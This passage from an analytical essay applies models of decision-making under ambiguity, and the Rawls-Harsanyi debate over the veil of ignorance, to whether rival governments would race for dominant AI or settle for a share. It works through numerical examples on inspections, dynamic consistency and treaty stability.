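Here μ(P) is the chooser's belief that P is the right distribution. If φ is a straight line, the score is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as utility rises, a forecast that is worse than average lowers the score more than one that is better by the same amount raises it, so the chooser is averse to ambiguity.

Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant ambiguity aversion corresponds to φ(x) = −(1/a)e^(−ax), where a larger coefficient a means more aversion. The race is worth 60 under one forecast and 92 under the other, and the share is worth 70 under both. The government is therefore indifferent when

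½e^(−60a) + ½e^(−92a) = e^(−70a)

Multiplying both sides by 2e^(70a) gives e^(10a) + e^(−22a) = 2. The left side is 1.98 at a = 0.05 and 2.01 at a = 0.053, so the government switches from racing to settling at about a = 0.052. As a grows without limit, the value of the race falls towards 60 and the smooth rule approaches maxmin.

Unlike alpha-maxmin, this rule depends on how belief is spread within the range. If the government thinks that 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are equally likely, the average is still 0.7 and the extremes are the same, but the switching coefficient roughly doubles, to 0.107. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses alpha-maxmin partly because it needs only the set of priors, with no beliefs or penalties attached to them. That makes alpha-maxmin easier to apply, but a government that thinks its lowest forecast very unlikely might reasonably want a rule that takes this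 into account.

### Penalising departures from a model

Economists who study monetary policy often have one working model and a general fear that it is wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent dealt with this by borrowing from robust control, a branch of engineering. The chooser considers every other model, but adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the working model. The general version, known as variational preferences, is

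V(f) = min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) }

where c(P) is the penalty. Machina and Siniscalchi explain it through an imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt the chooser but must pay c(P) for them. Maxmin is the special case in which the priors in C are free and all others are infinitely expensive.

Suppose the penalty is b(p − 0.7)², where p is the chance of winning the race. The value of racing is then the minimum of 20 + 80p + b(p − 0.7)², which occurs at p = 0.7 − 40/b and equals 76 − 1,600/b. The government switches between racing and settling at b ≈ 267, where the minimizing p is 0.55. It settles when b is smaller, because pessimistic models are then penalized less.

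Hansen and Sargent's own version, multiplier preferences, uses the penalty θR, where R is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With a reference chance of 0.7, it is

R = p ln(p/0.7) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.3)

and the minimisation gives the race a score of

−θ ln(0.7e^(−100/θ) + 0.3e^(−20/θ)).

Under this rule, racing is worth 72.5 at θ = 200, 70.0 at θ = 120 and 60.9 at θ = 50, so the government settles if θ is below about 120. At that threshold, it behaves as if its chance of winning were about 0.55. Racing with that chance is worth 63.7, and the penalty adds 6.3, which gives the total of 70.0.

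Multiplier preferences may not describe ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that, when no option has known odds, these preferences produce the same choices as expected utility with a more concave utility function. A government at the switching point acts like one that is sure p is 0.7 and values the share at 76 instead of 70. The two governments would differ only in their choices among gambles with known odds, and a race for AI includes no such gambles.

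### How far the switching points move

The switching points depend heavily on the value of the share, which is itself a guess.

| Rule | The government settles if | Share worth 65 | Share worth 70 | Share worth 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-maxmin | α is above | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Contamination | e is above | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Smooth, two forecasts | a is above | 0.136 | 0.052 | 0.008 |
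| Multiplier | θ is below | 68 | 120 | 680 |

If the share is worth 75, a very slightly cautious government settles under most of these rules, and above 76 an expected utility maximiser settles too. If the share is worth only 55, a government using alpha-maxmin or the smooth rule races however cautious it is, because the race is worth 60 even on the worst forecast. Contamination and multiplier preferences allow for odds below 0.5, so the race can be worth less than 60 under them. A government with these preferences would still settle for 55 if e were above 0.375 or θ below about 36.

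The rules also respond to different evidence. If new intelligence narrows the range for p to between 0.6 and 0.8, the switching value of α rises to 0.875. With the two forecasts now at 0.6 and 0.8, the switching value of a rises to about 0.34. Settling therefore requires much more caution under both rules. Contamination and multiplier preferences are unaffected because they start from the single estimate. If instead the estimate rises to 0.75 while the range stays as it was, the switching values become 0.17 for e and 70 for θ, and alpha-maxmin does not change.

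Raising the stakes also moves the smooth rule closer to maxmin. With a = 0.02 and the original numbers, the rule values the race at 73.5 and the share at 70, so the government races. If every utility were ten times as large and the government's attitude stayed the same, the race would be worth about 635 and the share 700, so it would settle. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) shows more generally that as stakes grow, the smooth rule becomes practically identical to maxmin, provided the coefficient of ambiguity aversion stays above some positive minimum. One could argue from this that a mildly cautious government should be extremely cautious about AI, because no other decision has such high stakes.

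The argument depends on the proviso. With φ(x) = ln x, aversion declines as utility rises. The race is then worth the square root of 60 × 92, or 74.3, and the government races no matter what number the stakes are multiplied by. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) cites experimental evidence that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off, which fits the logarithm better than the exponential. It is unclear whether the same holds for governments, or for prizes as large as dominance.

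### Telling a wide range from a strong dislike

None of these parameters measures a general level of caution. Multiplying every utility by ten, which only changes the units, leaves the switching values of α and e unchanged but lowers that of a to 0.0052 and raises that of θ to about 1,200. A coefficient of 0.05 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of utility.

The same penalty can have different effects, depending on what the government doubts. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, show that the smooth rule with an exponential φ is an entropy penalty, with a parameter of 1/a, on beliefs about which forecast is right. A penalty of 50 values the race at 60.9 if it applies to doubts about the outcome, so the government settles, but at 73.5 if it applies to doubts about the two forecasts, so the government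 races. Hansen and Miao also consider decisions over ever shorter intervals. If the penalty on doubts about the prior stays fixed, the caution disappears as the interval shrinks, so they see little reason to carry the parameter unchanged from one setting to another.

This is a problem for anyone borrowing a value of α from laboratory experiments. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that the best-fitting α was usually just above 0.5, but they measured it against the widest set of priors that the experiment allowed. With α = 0.55, the race scores 74.4 if p lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and 56 if p could be anything from 0 to 1. Racing is the better choice in the first case, and settling is better in the second.

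The same paper shows why choices alone may not reveal a person's set of priors. In its experiment, a subject with α = ¾ and the widest possible set makes the same choices as one with α = 1 and a narrower set. In the running example, a government with α = ¾ and a range of 0.5 to 0.9 scores the race at 68, as does a maxmin chooser with a range of 0.6 to 0.8. The two would also agree about every other bet on who wins. An observer could therefore describe the government as moderately averse to a lot of ambiguity or as extremely averse to less ambiguity.

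Suppose that reliable intelligence rules out any chance of winning below 0.6. The government with α = ¾ raises its score for the race to 74 and starts racing. The maxmin chooser had already excluded those odds, so it still settles. Two governments that look the same today can thus react differently to the same news, so a negotiator would want to know which rule each one follows.

Some economists believe they can separate the two explanations. Ghirardato and colleagues look for preferences that survive mixing both options with any third one, and infer the set of priors from those. They find that maxmin is the most ambiguity-averse rule possible for a given set. They concede that someone who notices ambiguity and ignores it will look like someone who sees none. Klibanoff and colleagues treat μ as belief and φ as taste, and object that a larger set of priors in the maxmin model could reflect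 either. But identifying μ directly requires bets on which forecast is correct. Machina and Siniscalchi note that one can settle such bets about an urn by opening it and counting the balls. After a race for AI, nobody could check whether the winner's chance of winning had been 0.5 or 0.9.

Caution does not always imply settlement, even when the share is certain. In this example, maxmin leads a government to settle, as do sufficiently cautious versions of the other rules. But a government can dislike ambiguity, follow any of those other rules consistently, and still race. An advocate of settlement would probably do better to argue that the share is worth 75 rather than 70, since this lowers the caution required under every rule in the table and does not depend on knowing how the government feels about unknown odds.

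### When the priors disagree

The rules so far always rank racing against settling. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops the requirement that a chooser be able to compare every pair of options. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set:

f is better than g if E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C

If the priors disagree, the chooser has no preference and keeps to the status quo.

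In the running example, the race is worth 80p − 50 more than the share. This is −10 at p = 0.5 and 22 at p = 0.9, so which option is better depends on the prior. A favourite that is already racing therefore keeps racing, and one that has already settled stays settled. The racing favourite would settle only if the share were worth more than 92, and the settled one would race only if it were worth less than 60. The rule has no attitude parameter, so the gap between these two values depends on the width of the range of priors.

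With the same priors, a maxmin chooser settles regardless of what it was doing before. This difference matters because the United States and China were both racing in late 2026. If Bewley's rule describes them, more ambiguity makes a settlement harder to reach, since a wider range of priors raises the share that a racing government would demand. The weaker side would accept 70 under every prior, because a race is worth at most 60 to it. A settlement fails if the favourite is racing, or if each side believes it is the favourite.

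The result also depends on what counts as the status quo. If it is the present pace of development, slowing down needs the support of every prior. But the status quo could also be the set of AI systems that exist today, in which case training a much more powerful one is the departure that needs this support. Racing then fails the test, because it is worse than the share at p = 0.5. Bewley's inertia does not determine which description is right. It suggests, though, that a favourite that would never agree to a moratorium during a race might keep one already in force, even with the same priors and utilities.

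## Rawls, Harsanyi and choosing without knowing who leads

So far each party has known whether it was ahead or behind. The favourite in the running example could turn down a share worth 70 because it expected 76 from a race, while the weaker side wanted to settle because it expected far less from one. One way to judge which arrangement would be fair is to ask what the parties would choose if they did not know which of them was ahead.

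In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), a revision of a 1971 book, the philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. The veil hides their talents, wealth, social position and goals, but leaves them with general knowledge of economics and psychology. In the case of AI, the parties would choose rules for its development without knowing whether they would lead or lag. Rawls had the institutions of a single society in mind, so applying the veil to rival states takes the theory beyond its intended use.

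Suppose the parties can choose between a race, an equal settlement, and an unequal settlement in which the leader stays dominant but guarantees the laggard a modest share.

| Arrangement | Better-off party | Worse-off party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Equal settlement | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Unequal settlement | 100 | 45 | 72.5 |

### Equal chances and the highest average

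The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device before Rawls did, in papers of 1953 and 1955, and restated the argument in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975). A wealthy capitalist who supports capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he would have to choose as if he had the same chance of being anyone in the society. If there are n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, his expected utility is

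(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

which is simply the average. A rational person behind the veil therefore picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. Harsanyi would prefer the equal settlement to a race, by 70 to 60, and the unequal settlement to both.

With two equal parties, the odds of winning no longer matter. One side gets 100 and the other gets 20 whoever was the favourite, so the race averages 60 for every value of p. Cheating matters much less too. If a broken settlement gives the cheat 100 and the victim 20, it also averages 60, and an equal settlement kept with chance k is worth

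70k + 60(1 − k) = 60 + 10k.

This is better than a race for any k above zero, because someone behind the veil is as likely to be the cheat as the victim. The cautious favourite who knew its position needed k to be at least 0.8.

However, Harsanyi averages over people, and the United States has only about a fifth of the two countries' combined population. If every citizen fared as well as their country, the unequal settlement would average 56 with the United States in the lead and 89 with China in the lead. A race would average 36 if the United States won and 84 if China won, so Harsanyi's rule would rank a Chinese victory above an equal settlement. Few advocates of settling would welcome this result, and the calculation still leaves out the large majority of people, who live in neither country.

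### Attention to the worst-off position

Rawls keeps the veil but rejects Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances. People behind the veil have no reason to think one position more likely than another, and Rawls thinks that ignorance is a poor basis for probabilities when the choice is fundamental and people must justify it to their descendants. Harsanyi makes the good reply that equal chances can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests count equally. This reply needs no evidence about likelihoods, but it makes the argument rest less on rational choice and more on morality from the start.

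Rawls recommends maximin only under the conditions that Gardiner later adapted: the odds are unknown, maximin secures a satisfactory minimum, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. He argues that the choice behind the veil meets all three to a high degree. The parties would therefore judge principles by the worst-off position and adopt the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least.

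The choice between a race and a guaranteed 70 fits these conditions quite well. The unequal settlement fits them less well because its worst position is worth 45, which a party might find disappointing but bearable. Caution alone is therefore a weaker argument against the unequal settlement than against the race.

Rawls would still reject the unequal settlement, for another reason. The parties start from an equal division and depart from it only if everyone gains, so those who gain least have a kind of veto. The laggard would lose 25 by moving from the equal settlement to the unequal one, so it would refuse. It would not object to an arrangement that gave the leader 100 and itself 71. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) stressed that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and he argued for the first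 without relying on the second.

### Small risks and large gains

Harsanyi thought that maximin led to absurd decisions. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but has to fly to Chicago to accept it. The worst outcome of staying is a dull job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York however safe the flight is. The same reasoning would stop people from crossing streets or driving over bridges.

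Suppose that in Harsanyi's example the dull job is worth 40, the good job 100 and death minus one million. An expected utility maximiser flies to the good job if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 17,000. A maxmin chooser also flies if every prior in their set puts the chance below that. Harsanyi's example is a serious objection to outcome maximin, but not to maxmin expected utility unless the set of priors includes absurdly high chances of a crash.

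Rawls agrees that maximin is unsuitable as a general rule and discusses a similar difficulty, in which one option yields 0 or n, depending on the circumstances, and another yields 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second. When n is 1,000, that means giving up a possible 1,000 to be sure of at least a thousandth. Rawls replies that a just society would not face such choices, because equal liberties, open access to good positions and a competitive economy would keep gains for the best-off connected to gains for the worst-off. Nothing comparable connects the United States and China. Two states could easily face a choice between 70 each and an arrangement worth 100 to one and 69.9 to the other. Maximin favours 70 each, but it would be hard to defend refusing the other arrangement to spare one state a loss of 0.1.

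Harsanyi also attacked the difference principle with medical examples. Suppose two patients have pneumonia, and a doctor has only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy and the other is dying of cancer. The difference principle would give the antibiotic to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do the healthier patient far more good. Rawls answered in 1974 that the principle was meant for the large institutions of society, never for small decisions like this one. Harsanyi called the reply "singularly inept", since a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people a decision must affect before its morality changes. Harsanyi seems to have the stronger argument. Either way, setting rules for who controls advanced AI is among the largest decisions there are, so Rawls could not use this reply to exempt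 it from the principle.

Finally, Harsanyi argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Someone offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses treats the result they pick as at least as likely as the other. A maximin chooser likewise behaves as if the worst outcome were certain. But people who make Ellsberg's choices do not behave as if they had any single probability. Harsanyi could call them irrational for breaking the Bayesian postulates, but Rawls disputes that those postulates apply to someone who has no evidence.

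Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not from a mistake about decision theory. Rawls wants terms that each person could accept from the others, while Harsanyi wants an impersonal judgement based on the sum of everyone's utility. This seems right about the unequal settlement, where the dispute is over whether the leader's extra 30 can make up for the laggard's loss of 25.

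### More weight for the worse off

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) gives the worse-off party more weight than Harsanyi does, but not absolute priority. Buchak's choosers have equal chances of each position, as Harsanyi's do, but they care more about how things go if they are unlucky. Rawls conceded that sensible people behind the veil might be so averse to risk that maximising average utility would come close to the difference principle in practice.

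For two positions, worth b and w with b the better, the score is

w + r(½)(b − w)

where r is a function that measures the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(½) is 0.5, this is the average, and if it is 0, only the worse position counts. The unequal settlement scores 45 + 55r(½), which exceeds 70 only if r(½) is above about 0.45. Someone only slightly more cautious than Harsanyi therefore chooses the equal settlement.

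Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil reach a similar compromise by a different route, through ambiguity. Their "ignorant observer" has no single probability of being each person and considers every possible distribution over identities. Under their strictest conditions, the observer scores an arrangement by a weighted average of Harsanyi's score and Rawls's:

(1 − t) × average + t × worst position.

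This is the contamination model of the previous section, with equal chances as the estimate in doubt. The unequal settlement scores 72.5 − 27.5t, so the observer prefers the equal one if t is above about 0.09. This rule and Buchak's can always be made to agree when there are only two positions, but they differ when there are more, because Buchak's cautious chooser also gives extra weight to the second-worst position, while the ignorant observer gives it only to the worst.

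Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Buchak's approach can recommend choices that guarantee a worse distribution. In a constructed example, r(x) = x² and AI is equally likely to disappoint or to succeed. An equal plan gives both parties 30 if AI disappoints and 80 if it succeeds. An unequal plan gives them 25 and 42 if it disappoints, and 75 and 92 if it succeeds. Once the result is known, the equal plan has the better distribution either way, scoring 30 to 29.25 or 80 to 79.25. But someone behind the veil who treats the unequal plan's four possible outcomes as one gamble scores it at 43.9 and the equal plan at 42.5, and so picks the plan that is certain to have the worse distribution. This is a problem for a rule meant to govern AI, because nobody knows how large the benefits will be.

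In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) defends Rawls by attacking an earlier step in Buchak's argument, the assumption of equal chances that she shares with Harsanyi. Without that assumption, her risk function has no probabilities to weight.

### Experiments behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested which principle people choose for an AI system when they do not know their own position. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four harvesting trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best fields. Some participants knew their field when they chose and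 others did not. The other three group members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though with a very wide margin of error. In the next three they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The effect was not significant in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B".

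The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. This round most resembles an AI agreement, because it tests whether people stand by a choice once they know they are ahead. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the disadvantaged chose the same principle again when it would leave them worse off, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest showed no such difference. But the second round was hypothetical and the largest harvest bonus was £1.50, whereas a government asked to give up dominance would face a far stronger temptation.

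Participants' reasons appear closer to Rawls's moral ideal than to his argument from caution. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk. The comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fairer" may only describe the choice. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, whereas earlier experiments that Weidinger and colleagues review found support for a mixture of guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total. Under that mixture, the unequal settlement would be acceptable if the minimum were 40 but not if it were 50.

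Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2017), in *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, seem to have found the opposite. In three experiments, reasoning behind a veil made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, for instance by pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. People may well protect the worst-off when they can and otherwise try to save the most lives, which would reconcile the results. Somebody dies whatever happens on the footbridge, so the worst position is equally bad either way and maximin cannot separate the options. But for someone equally likely to be any of the six people, pushing raises the chance of survival from one in six to five in six. Maximin also cannot separate a race from a settlement if both could end in extinction.

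### What a leader has reason to accept

Real governments know roughly who is ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts Rawls with John Locke, whose parties to a social contract know their own wealth, sex and talents. Rawls thought such parties could rationally agree to a state in which only men of property had political rights, because those without property would still gain something by joining. Negotiations over AI resemble Locke's contract far more than Rawls's. A laggard that expects 28 from a race might accept the unequal settlement out of weakness, so its consent would not show that the terms were fair.

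An imaginary agreement also doesn't bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its purpose is to help people work out what their own convictions about justice require. A leader who expects 76 from a race and has no such convictions loses 6 by accepting the equal settlement, and learning what it would have chosen behind a veil does not change that. A laggard has good reason to bring up the veil, so the leader is likely to be suspicious of it.

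A leader could also use the veil to defend an unequal settlement, by telling the laggard that it would have accepted the settlement even at the risk of being the laggard itself. Rawls considers a slaveholder who defends slavery to his slaves in this way. Rawls thinks the slaves cannot rebut him by pointing out that he never took the risk, since nobody ever chooses behind the veil. They have to show that people behind the veil would reject the principle he relies on. A laggard would have to do the same, and might fail against a follower of Harsanyi.

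The choice made behind the veil comes closest to the self-interested one when nobody knows who is ahead. An expected utility maximiser settles for 70 if its chance of winning is below 0.625, so two sides that agree about the odds both want to settle when each side's chance is between 0.375 and 0.625. If one side's chance is higher than that, it would settle only out of a sense of fairness, because of ambiguity aversion, or for a better offer.

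## Models over time: will a cautious signatory keep the agreement?

An agreement on AI would have to last for years. Each party would keep learning about the technology and its rival, and would keep deciding whether to stay. In Powell's model, a rising state breaks its promises because its power has grown. A party that uses maxmin may want to leave even though its power is unchanged and it expected the news that changed its mind.

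Economists call a chooser dynamically consistent if it follows through on the plan it judged best at the start, unless something unforeseen happens. The plan can include changes of course, so a government that plans to leave if inspectors find a hidden data centre, and then does so, is consistent. Expected utility maximisers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are always dynamically consistent, but maxmin choosers often are not.

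### A reversal on expected news

Ellsberg also described an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) studies a version in which the chance of drawing the colour that corresponds to black is between 1/6 and 1/2.

A bet that pays on black or yellow wins with a chance of two thirds, whatever the mix. A bet that pays on red or yellow has a chance that could be as low as one half, because there may be few yellow balls. A maxmin chooser therefore prefers black-or-yellow. Then somebody draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. If the chooser applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, the chance of red now lies between 0.40 and 0.67 and the chance of black between 0.33 and 0.60. Red has the higher minimum, so the chooser wants to switch to red-or-yellow.

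Nobody with a single prior would do this. Both bets pay on yellow, so yellow contributes equally to both, and ruling it out scales up the chances of red and black by the same factor. For the maxmin chooser, however, yellow also removed the uncertainty about one bet's odds. Any shortage of black balls meant more yellow ones, so black and yellow together had known odds. Once yellow is ruled out, that bet depends on black alone, whose odds are unknown.

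In the AI version, settling is the bet on black or yellow, and racing is the bet on red or yellow. Yellow is the case in which AI advances so little that a party does well either way. To keep the urn's structure, suppose a good outcome is worth 70 and a bad one 20 under either option.

| | Red: only racing pays | Black: only settling pays | Yellow: AI stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 20 | 70 | 70 |
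| Race | 70 | 20 | 70 |

At the start, settling scores 53.3 and racing scores 45, so the government signs. A few years later, the government learns that AI has not stalled. Settling now scores 36.7 and racing scores 40, so it wants to leave. It knew when it signed that it would learn whether AI had stalled, and the news gave it no information about whether its rival was honest or who would win a race.

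The reversal happens for any range of probabilities for black that is symmetrical around one third, however narrow. It is more sensitive to the value of winning. The government signs and then wants to leave if winning a race is worth between about 62 and 95, but it never signs if winning is worth 100, as dominance is in the running example.

The example also needs an odd pattern of ignorance, in which the government is sure that racing alone will succeed in a third of cases but has little idea how the rest divide between a stall and a settlement that works. A share that is certain to be honoured avoids the problem, because it is worth 70 before and after the news. The risk therefore arises when the guarantee is in doubt, which in practice is nearly always. The reversal can also go the other way. If red and black are swapped, the government starts out racing and wants to settle once a stall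 is ruled out.

Bewley's rule would keep the signatory in the agreement, because after the news some priors favour racing and others favour settling.

### When an inspection widens the doubt

Inspections can help a cautious government by narrowing its range of priors, but they can also widen it. Statisticians call it dilation when a range of probabilities grows whatever the new evidence turns out to be.

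Suppose the favourite in the running example is confident that its rival has exactly a 0.9 chance of keeping a settlement. Settling is then worth 65 and racing is worth 60. Inspectors offer to visit the rival for free and declare its behaviour clean or suspicious. The favourite knows that their verdict is equally likely to be right whether the rival is honest or cheating, but not how likely that is. The chance could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9.

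| | Chance that the rival keeps the settlement | Score for settling |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.90 | 65 |
| Clean verdict | 0.69 to 0.99 | 54.6 |
| Suspicious verdict | 0.50 to 0.97 | 45 |

After either verdict, the government would rather race. If it foresees this, it will turn the inspectors away, and would give up as much as 5 units of utility to avoid hearing their verdict. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. A Bayesian can always ignore a verdict, and so cannot expect to lose by hearing it.

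The problem in this example arises because the inspectors' verdicts may be wrong more than half the time. This could happen if a cheat that had prepared for the visit looked cleaner than an honest rival whose ordinary civilian data centres raised awkward questions. If the government knew that the inspectors were right at least half the time, a clean verdict could no longer lower its confidence. It would still prefer not to hear from them, because it would leave the agreement after a suspicious verdict, even though that verdict might be very weak evidence of cheating. It would welcome the inspection only if it knew that the inspectors were right at least 69 per cent of the time.

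This qualifies the earlier conclusion that verification matters more to cautious governments than the size of the share. Verification helps if the parties have good reason to trust the method. An untested method might do harm, and a government that refuses it isn't necessarily hiding anything.

### Whether the reversal is irrational

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an early draft of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique, bases its case against Ellsberg's choices on examples like these. Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains it to them without adding new information. They think people would be embarrassed to learn where ambiguity aversion leads over time.

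A chooser who does not foresee the reversal can end up with less in every possible case. Suppose that joining the settlement costs a fee of 1. The government pays, hears that AI has not stalled, and leaves to race. It is then where it would have been if it had raced from the beginning, minus the fee. A chooser who foresees the reversal avoids this loss, but will give up some payoff to remain ignorant. The government in the first example knows that if it is free to change its mind, it will end up racing, which scores 45. If it could avoid learning whether AI had stalled, it would keep to the settlement, which scores 53.3.

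A third kind of chooser sticks to the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this lets sunk costs affect later decisions. In their example, translated to the colours used here, a person can pay 3 in advance so that yellow pays 10 instead of nothing. The person then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets on red or black for a prize of 10. Someone who has paid should plan to bet on black, while someone who has not should plan to bet on red. If the ball is not yellow, the payment is lost and both people face the same bets with the same information, yet they choose differently.

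In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that what Al-Najjar and Weinstein call an absurdity is a trade-off. A theorist might want three things: to allow every attitude to ambiguity, to have people carry out their plans, and to have each later choice depend only on what can still happen. Expected utility provides the last two because it excludes ambiguity aversion. A theorist who allows every attitude to ambiguity has to give up one of the other two. Siniscalchi agrees that ending up worse off in every case is irrational, but thinks that people who accept the other consequences after reflecting on them have no reason to be ashamed.

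Siniscalchi also denies that such people dislike information. When they refuse it, they are choosing less information in exchange for a better chance of carrying out their plan. Similarly, someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2 has not shown a love of risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. If the government could bind itself in advance, free information could never hurt it, since it could commit to ignoring whatever it learned.

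Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated part of this reply. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting a physical craving, whereas an ambiguity-averse person is fighting their own way of thinking and could just change it. This may be right about a person betting on an urn, but it is less convincing about a government, because the ministers who sign an agreement are often out of office when the news arrives. They can't reason their successors out of a preference, so they have an ordinary motive to bind them.

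In the same exchange, Mukerji (2009) objected in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling* that many of the arguments do not apply to several newer models, and that Ellsberg's urns are not the best illustration of why sensible people might take ambiguity into account. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledged in *Rejoinder* that Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler had exposed important weaknesses in the foundations of economics, since the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. This is a large concession for decisions about AI, where forming beliefs is the hard part.

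Siniscalchi's reply seems to succeed as a defence of the theory. It is less reassuring to a negotiator, because a signatory may refuse inspections or withdraw whether or not it is entitled to. Siniscalchi closes by asking for evidence about how people actually behave, which Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) have since studied in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*.

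### Restoring consistency, and the price

Epstein and Schneider preserve consistency by restricting the set of priors. They call a set rectangular if combining any belief in it about the next piece of news with any belief in it about what follows gives a prior that is also in the set. In the urn, the chance that the ball is not yellow lies between 1/2 and 5/6, and the chance of red given that it is not yellow lies between 0.40 and 0.67. A rectangular set must contain every pairing of values from these two ranges, including pairings that the original set ruled out.

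This removes the reversal, but the chance of red, which everybody knows is one third, now ranges from 0.20 to 0.56. Black-or-yellow scores 0.44 and red-or-yellow 0.50, so the chooser prefers red-or-yellow from the start. Likewise, the government is consistent because it never signs. Epstein and Schneider accept this and conclude that consistency is problematic in such cases. They also distinguish the probabilities a person considers possible from the set that guides the person's choices, which may be larger because it reflects planning ahead.

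They find rectangular sets much more natural when uncertainty arrives in steps. In one example, a quantity goes up or down by one each period, and the chance of a rise always lies within the same range. A government that watched a rival's progress year by year might well think this way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the approach sets aside inconvenient kinds of news, even ordinary news such as learning that a ball is not yellow.

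Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. If the first announcement is whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular and no reversal occurs.

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) keeps both the original set and the original plan by updating only some of the priors. Once yellow is ruled out, the chooser who bet on black-or-yellow discards every prior under which red is more likely than black. The chance of black is then between 0.5 and 0.6, so the chooser stays with black and the government stays in the agreement. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the method to other ambiguity-averse rules and to regret-based rules.

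The drawback is that beliefs depend on earlier choices and on the other options available. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on red, and the same announcement may require the chooser to discard the opposite priors. Two governments with identical intelligence could believe different things about a rival because one had signed an agreement and the other had not. Siniscalchi gives an example in which the same news leaves a person with a single probability if yellow would have paid, and with a set of probabilities if it would not. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that ambiguity comes from a lack of information. Following the rule is like ignoring doubts about a treaty after signing it, which may be loyalty or wishful thinking, depending on whether the doubts about the rival are correct.

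In the remaining approach, the chooser plans around its own future behaviour, and the priors and the updating stay the same. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) develops the idea that a person picks the best plan among those they will actually follow. One of its examples shows how much the ability to make a binding commitment can matter.

When this example is applied to an agreement, a government does well if it stays with an honest rival or leaves a cheating one. The chance that the rival is honest could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. The government knows that inspectors are right 90 per cent of the time. Without an inspection, it can be sure of only a 5 per cent chance of doing well. If it commits in advance to following the inspectors' verdict, the chance is 90 per cent.

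If the government can't commit, it does the opposite of what the inspectors advise. Under the most pessimistic prior, the rival is almost always a cheat and every clean verdict is an error, so after a clean verdict the government's lowest chance of doing well by staying is zero. Leaving gives it at least a 5 per cent chance, so it leaves. By the same reasoning, it stays after a suspicious verdict. Its overall chance of doing well is 10 per cent, which is better than with no inspection but far worse than with a commitment. This is a disturbing result for maxmin with prior-by-prior updating, because hardly anyone would defend acting against advice that is usually right.

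### Treaty terms that might help

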